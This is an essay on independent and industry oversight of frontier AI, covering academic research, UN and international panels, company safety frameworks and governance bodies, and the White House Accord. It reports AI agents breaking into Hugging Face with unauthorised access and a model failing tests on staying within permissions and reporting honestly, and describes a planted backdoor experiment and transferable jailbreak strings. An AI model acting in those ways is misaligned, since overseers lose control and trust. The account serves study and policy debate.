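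In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days before they met, the US had tightened its limits on Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips. Those limits may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to hide its chips, which would make later inspections harder.

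The incident channel is more modest but could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could stop China from retaliating. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The caller also has to know what happened, and for a week after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

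## Academics and scientific panels

University professors can't give AI companies orders or make them answer questions. But professors with tenure are unusually free to spend decades on one question, and they should not lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding. Their rivals also have a reason to check their work, because scientists build reputations by correcting one another.

Academics' most important strength for future generations is that they can study a problem for decades. In 1958 the chemist Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the air on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He kept the project going until he died in 2005, despite repeated threats to its funding. Within a few years his measurements showed that carbon dioxide was building up, about three decades before governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992.

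Open criticism has already corrected some claims about AI. In 2022 researchers, mostly from Google, reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. That would worry any overseer, since a dangerous ability might appear without warning. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. If a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will answer about 3% of the questions correctly, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will answer 59% correctly. Steady improvement on each digit then looks like a sudden jump in the score. The argument did not settle whether all such jumps are illusions, but other researchers could check it.

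Tenure protects a professor's salary but doesn't guarantee access to frontier models. Doctoral students and junior researchers, who don't have tenure, do much of the daily work. Journals reward new results, but an overseer has to repeat the same routine test on every new model.

### Models, computers and researchers

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, universities built one, and companies and universities built another five together, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The research organisation Epoch AI selected the models, and its list doesn't include every model built that year. The chapter's web version gives higher totals for the US and China, so the exact share may have changed.

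An overseer needs to know how a company built its models, though she doesn't need to build any herself. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used to train several of their largest models.

Academics also lack computing power. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. The team also trained a model in 18 days using only four chips, whereas its makers had used 64 chips for three days. But that model had a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about a thousandth as many as the largest models whose size is public.

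Public supercomputers help only a little. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the largest machines open to British academics, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The AI Index puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so Isambard-AI has about 0.03% of it.

Many researchers have moved to industry, where the computing power is. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. That trend may since have reversed. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a third-party summary of the AI Index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia. This is weak evidence about senior researchers, to whom companies can offer far more than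 universities can.

The prospect of a job at a frontier AI developer can affect people who never take one. For example, a professor who hopes to place her students at a developer has a reason to soften her criticism of it.

### What each kind of access allows

How much a researcher can check depends on what the developer lets her see.

| Access | What she can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
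| Public interface | How the model responds to the questions she thinks of asking | Whether it would behave differently in a situation she hasn't tried |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, which inputs break its safeguards, and what it can do after further training | Where a behaviour came from |
| Training data | Whether the data contained illegal material or the answers to a test | How the finished model uses what it learned |
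| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company tested the model as it claims | What the company never recorded |

The public interface is good for finding common faults. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a researcher who samples 30,000 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it. Random sampling is far less useful when a fault appears only in response to a trigger. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Researchers with access to the models' internal workings later built a simple detector that almost always distinguished the two behaviours. They had planted the fault themselves, though, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

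Published weights can also help academics examine closed models. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou at Carnegie Mellon University used open models to compute strings of odd characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights were secret. Attackers can use this method too.

Academics can also check training data when it is public. The Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. In December 2023 it reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders can't search the private training data behind most frontier models this way.

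Timing limits all these checks. Academics usually get a model when the public does, after the developer has decided it is safe enough to sell. They seldom see the more capable models a company keeps for internal use.

### Who controls an independent evaluation

A researcher may design a test herself and still need someone else's permission to run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separated control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, money and model access it needs. They also asked whether evaluators' resources were adequate, on what terms they got them, and whether they could publish, repeat and continue the work without anyone's approval.

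The review started with more than 200 documents about AI evaluation in Africa, assessed 47 and kept 12 projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers each classified every project independently, then settled their disagreements.

| Pattern | Projects | Who was in control | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | 4 | Outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
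| Dependent innovation | 5 | Africans led the design but did not control the resources needed to test models | Partial in three; the other two ran no models |
| Constrained independence | 3 | Africans led the design and controlled at least some of the resources | High in two, partial in one |

The two projects with high independence were Sunbird AI's study of speech recognition in Uganda and a South African project on sentiment analysis, which detects whether a text is positive or negative. Control over the design alone never gave more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treated a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls, but a company's free computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Treating a grant this way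 is fair while it lasts, but a researcher who needs another one next year may still think about what the funder wants to hear.

In one study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans to a team in Barcelona, which ran the whole evaluation on a single consumer graphics card. The hospitals had no say in the design and lacked the expertise to carry out the analysis, so more chips would not have helped them.

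A second set of cases suggests that poverty is only part of the explanation. Ten government AI institutes ran three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. Kenya wrote new tests for fraud and phishing in the third, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada, which is a rich country, ran a model in any of the exercises. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. In the third exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring system.

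The study did not sample universities in wealthy countries, but many of them depend on developers in similar ways. A professor in California who tests a closed model with free credits also relies on the company to keep her account open. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers control the terms even for professional outside evaluators and may allow them very little time.

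### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Testing a model's safeguards often means asking it for things that the company's terms of use forbid. Testers can lose their accounts for this and may fear a lawsuit. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned his account, and then the new ones he opened to continue testing.

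In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise good-faith researchers legal protection from lawsuits if they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour against account suspension. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

The companies agreed to part of this. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta also offered some protection but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrass either company can't rely much on it. Fewer companies promised not to close researchers' accounts.

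Public law gives researchers little protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused AI researchers an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. One reason was that many of their difficulties came from companies' terms of service and account bans, which the exemption would not have changed.

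Companies have reason to be cautious, because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outsiders, such as universities, approve researchers in advance. A developer could still suspend an account that was causing harm, but it would no longer be the only one to judge its critics' motives.

### Industry money

Companies can also influence academics by paying them. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure these financial ties in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies to the tobacco industry.

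One study examined 135 professors working on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding could be established, 48 (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies. The share among all 135 could be anywhere from 36% to 74%, depending on how many of the other 52 had also received such money. Of the 33 professors who studied AI ethics and whose finances were known, 32 had some financial tie to these companies, counting past employment.

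These numbers do not prove bias, because the study counted ties to industry but did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. Companies may fund the best researchers, or people who already agreed with them. Some professors also criticise the companies that pay them. The four elite universities in the study may have closer ties to industry than most.

Evidence from medicine makes the worry reasonable. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. This can happen without fraud, because a sponsor can choose a question or comparison that suits its product. In AI, an honest professor may spend her career on the safety problems that companies like to fund and never study those that would slow the companies down. The same concern applies to charities worried about catastrophic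 risk, which fund a good deal of AI safety research.

Companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the projects. This kind of separation worked with the Indian auditors. However, the fund would not give researchers access to models, which may be worth more to them than money.

### Panels that advise governments

A scientific panel can tell governments what researchers collectively know, which is hard to learn from individual papers. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, he led 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

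That edition was already dated when it appeared, because the writers had stopped work in early December 2024 and OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, later that month. Bengio had to add a note about the results. His team published two shorter updates in late 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. *Time* magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition.

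The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or institution. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Employees of AI companies can serve, though UN employees can't. The panel's work excludes military AI, so it can't assess the autonomous weapons that might help a regime entrench itself.

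UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the AI panel, according to Inquirer. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged it to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

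The UN panel produced its first report in about three months. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that is much like Collingridge's. The panel also found little evidence about whether existing AI rules work, and warned that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

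On 21 September, two months after OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the case. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusion that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable systems could be controlled, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

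The panel worked quickly for a UN body, but its mandate is to analyse existing research, and it cannot demand companies' records or question their staff. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had published less, the panel would have had less to analyse. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so governments should not treat its agreement with his other report as fully independent confirmation.

The obvious model for both reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. It also reviews existing research without recommending policies, but governments approve each report's summary line by line. This takes a long time and gives oil-producing countries a chance to weaken the wording, but it also makes the result hard for governments to disown. The UN's AI panel controls its own text, so it can move faster, but governments are less committed to its findings. The IPCC's latest complete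 cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023, so an AI cycle over the same years would have started before ChatGPT existed and ended after its release.

The IPCC's history also shows that scientific agreement can achieve little on its own. Its first report helped bring about the 1992 climate treaty, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

Panels that seek consensus may also understate danger. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists, including the IPCC's authors, had tended to make predictions that were too mild. Maria Ressa, the AI panel's other co-chair, said it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's report still discusses catastrophic outcomes and AI systems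 that disobey instructions. But an unlikely disaster that experts disagree about may get less space than its importance to later generations justifies.

Climate scientists have a large advantage over AI researchers because they can take measurements without industry's permission. Keeling, for example, didn't need an oil company's approval to measure carbon dioxide from a mountain. When a developer runs a model only internally, researchers can't study it unless the developer gives them access.

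The UN panel could also disappear. It relies partly on voluntary contributions, and its first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that opens in 2027.

### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes gone beyond giving advice and restrained their own research. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, the colleagues complied.

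About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Harmless work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they might be liable if someone fell ill, which gave them a self-interested reason to be careful. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose their federal grants.

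The scientists noticed a possible danger, stopped, and wrote rules before anyone was hurt. Fifty years later, no known epidemic has come from this research. But the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared, and the NIH soon relaxed the guidelines, so the lack of an epidemic is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems.

The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Deliberate misuse was a real risk, because the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Participants also paid little attention to business, although Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the following year. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

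The public had almost no part in it either, apart from journalists who could watch. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents without training in biology to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Its conclusion was much the same as the experts', but the people living near the laboratories now had some say in the risk.

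The pause succeeded partly because the people who called for it had influence over those doing the experiments. They worked in a fairly small field, mostly with public money, and a delay of some months threatened no one's company. AI researchers tried something similar in March 2023, with an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio, but few of them had any say over what the leading companies trained, and none of those companies stopped.

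## AI companies and industry bodies overseeing themselves

Biologists were able to pause gene-splicing experiments in 1974 because they ran the laboratories. Frontier AI developers have similar control over their own experiments, and their managers can stop a training run without waiting for a court order. But most of the people who could order a stop own shares in the company, and they know that rivals may carry on.

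At most developers, only the ordinary board of directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have added bodies whose members are supposed to put the public first. Many large developers have published safety frameworks, so outsiders should know in advance under what conditions a company intends to stop.

### What safety frameworks promise

A developer's own managers write its safety framework, sometimes with the board's approval. The document cannot stop anything by itself.

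*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100%. Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

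Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly high standard does not fully explain the low scores. The table shows the six companies that later signed the White House Accord, together with Naver, a South Korean internet company.

| Company | Overall | Risk committee of the board | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit |
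|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

These scores measure what companies wrote in one document. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation above it but scored nothing for outside oversight, presumably because its framework gives the foundation no role. Naver scored 90% on board oversight because its framework gives the board or its risk committee the final decision, but that does not show whether the directors understand AI. The researchers worked at SaferAI and disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

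No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop if its safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its highest danger level but did not mention withdrawing models already in use. Meta's promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival's model could do the same. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. xAI also released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation its framework had led people to expect.

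### OpenAI's committee and foundation

OpenAI's score of 90% is based on its Safety and Security Committee. A Safety Advisory Group below the committee reviews test results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who can also make decisions without the group. The committee can demand reports and review the leaders' decisions, which the board can reverse.

The committee is part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, so its members are foundation directors. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general, who had to clear the restructuring, obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. This is a strong formal power, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on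 the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, the computer science professor who chairs the committee.

The committee is not publicly known to have stopped anything. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may not have heard of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, and directors cannot reverse a decision they don't know about.

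They rely on what the staff who assess the risks tell them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed later addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), to the committee and others.

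The board of OpenAI's non-profit has used its greatest power, dismissing the chief executive, only once. In November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. To stop a frontier developer, a board evidently needs the support of the company's staff as well as the legal right.

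### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined three other trustees in July 2026, with a fifth to follow. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Because the company's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, the trust is the closest thing in the industry to a proxy for future generations.

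The trust appoints four of the company's seven directors and can remove them. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it would have to find directors willing to do so. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers, which gives it information that does not come entirely from the managers it oversees.

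A single share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on many matters, including the election of the other directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Because the trust controls the board, stock exchange rules excuse Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company is using this exemption to put its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose first two members were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, so Anthropic would probably score more than 25% on board oversight today.

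Under the trust's original rules, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, a provision that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called a "failsafe". Dissolving the trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one co-founder could therefore block dissolution. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

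Company insiders overseeing their own AI would have a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Each co-founder's shares were then worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. A safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would reduce the value of each co-founder's shares by at least $1 billion and the average employee's by about $2.2 million. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the temptation to avoid such a delay but doesn't remove it.

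The trust isn't publicly known to have blocked a model or removed a director either. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped delay the model, but that this came "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". This is an outsider's interpretation, and it doesn't show what the trust would do if the founders disagreed with it.

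The people the trust is meant to benefit cannot enforce its purpose either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits with the public interest. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors directly for failing to do so.

### Promises to pause and actual pauses

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, was unusually strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new danger level and it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

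The old promise may have been weaker than it looked. Stelling and colleagues found that the previous version of the Responsible Scaling Policy already let Anthropic consider lower safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capabilities without them. Readers of the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what Anthropic had originally meant. One argued that it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when other developers delayed too.

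The change has a reasonable defence, because a pause by one careful company could hand the lead to a careless one. Outsiders also learn more from a promise the company means to keep than from one it would abandon under pressure. But at most one developer can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same condition, no more than one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would.

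Yet developers paused some of their work several times later that year. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI again paused training of some of its most advanced models.

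These pauses slowed the companies down, and no law required them. But they lasted only weeks, and they followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had gained access they weren't supposed to have. A company that pauses after a break-in may be acting responsibly, but it may also be trying to avoid lawsuits and new laws.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because tests, rather than an accident, revealed the problems. The model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*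 (CBS News) also quotes her describing a trade-off in which a model that persists with difficult tasks is more likely to overstep its permissions. OpenAI gave up a real improvement by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less "lazy" than earlier models.

The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and added two more GPT-6 models the week before the announcement. It also told reporters that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. And cancelling a release does not by itself prevent a company from using the model internally, where the Hugging Face break-in began. The year's record shows that frontier developers will accept modest losses for safety, but it does not show whether one would pause for a year while a rival overtook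 it.

### Why pausing alone is expensive

At a conference in November, Altman described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it bad, NPR reported. Two companies might both keep racing even if both would prefer to stop.

Suppose developers A and B share a market worth $100 billion. If both pause development or both continue, each earns $50 billion. If only one pauses, it earns $20 billion and its rival earns $80 billion. Each developer that continues also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $200 billion, so it reduces each company's expected earnings by $20 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

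| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A continues** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

A and B each earn $10 billion more by continuing than by pausing, whatever the other does. So both continue and earn $10 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if both had paused. Continuing brings a company $30 billion in extra sales and costs it only $20 billion in expected damage, because its rival bears the other $20 billion. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, including later generations.

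If A's lead is long enough that pausing would lose it less than $20 billion in sales, pausing becomes its better choice even if B continues. This fits Gadinis's view of the Mythos delay and the condition in Anthropic's new policy. It also suggests that developers will be least likely to show restraint when several of them have similarly advanced AI.

The faster AI progresses, the further a company falls behind its rivals when it pauses. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate, mostly because its researchers were using AI tools. If rivals have sped up as much, a three-month pause now would put a company as far behind as a six-month pause would have before.

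Real developers make this choice repeatedly, so each could agree to pause for as long as the other does. This would require them to be able to check on each other. In September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who might be able to confirm a pause. The example also assumes both companies agree about the danger. An executive who believed continuing added only one percentage point to the risk would see little reason to stop under any arrangement.

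On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure. He may well mean it, but the listing also gave the company many more shareholders, who can react to every delay by selling.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

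1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

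The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no penalties or new legal requirements, although it acknowledges that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

On paper, this would be a large improvement for most of the signatories. Four of the six scored 10% or less for a board risk committee in 2025, and none scored above 25% for internal audit. But the company hires everyone in the second and third layers, and its own directors make up the fourth, so all the layers could fail together, as they did in Hurwicz's corrupt agency. The external auditor could provide separate evidence, but only if she is willing to upset the company that pays her.

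At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the president's Super Intelligence Force agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

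These dates are useful because outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, though it will be much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. The companies will also choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A company could set a low standard and pass an honest audit against it.

In the payoff table's example, any penalty above $10 billion for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both developers. California's $1 million fines fall far short, and the accord has none. When buying AI, the government could favour companies that comply, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue one that falsely claimed to comply, but neither measure is part of the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer, so the signatories can still point to rivals that have promised nothing.

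### How nuclear operators policed one another

Industries have sometimes regulated themselves well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it turned much of the American public against nuclear power and brought costly new rules for every plant. By the end of the year, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because each company believed another accident anywhere could ruin them all.

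Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear them in front of one another at an annual meeting, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. A company with a bad plant therefore faces pressure from other chief executives, who know enough to judge its excuses and whose own companies could suffer from its mistakes.

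INPO relied on a regulator when peer pressure failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and the chief executive soon left.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, probably deserves some of the credit, but the government tightened its rules in the same years. Neither INPO nor the tighter rules prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid ate most of the way through the reactor's steel lid over several years before workers found the damage in 2002.

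### Responsible Care and the Frontier Model Forum

The chemical industry faced a similar crisis in December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. But in the programme's first decade, no outside auditor checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies that ignored them.

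In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the Responsible Care programme were cleaning up faster than non-members. They used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each substance by its toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, so that large plants would not look dirty merely because of their size.

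King and Lenox found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's good name. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, self-regulation attracts companies that want the reputation without the expense. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so the slower progress may have had other causes, but the study found no evidence that membership helped.

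In two later papers, both published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care raised pollution at members' plants by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation may therefore work well against harm to the companies themselves but badly against harm to other people. That is discouraging for future generations, because a company's decisions can harm them long after it has taken its profit.

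The AI industry's nearest equivalent to these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Sharing this information is worthwhile because attacks like the one Zou's team found can work on several companies' models. But the forum does not send inspectors to grade its members and has no power to fine them or stop a model.

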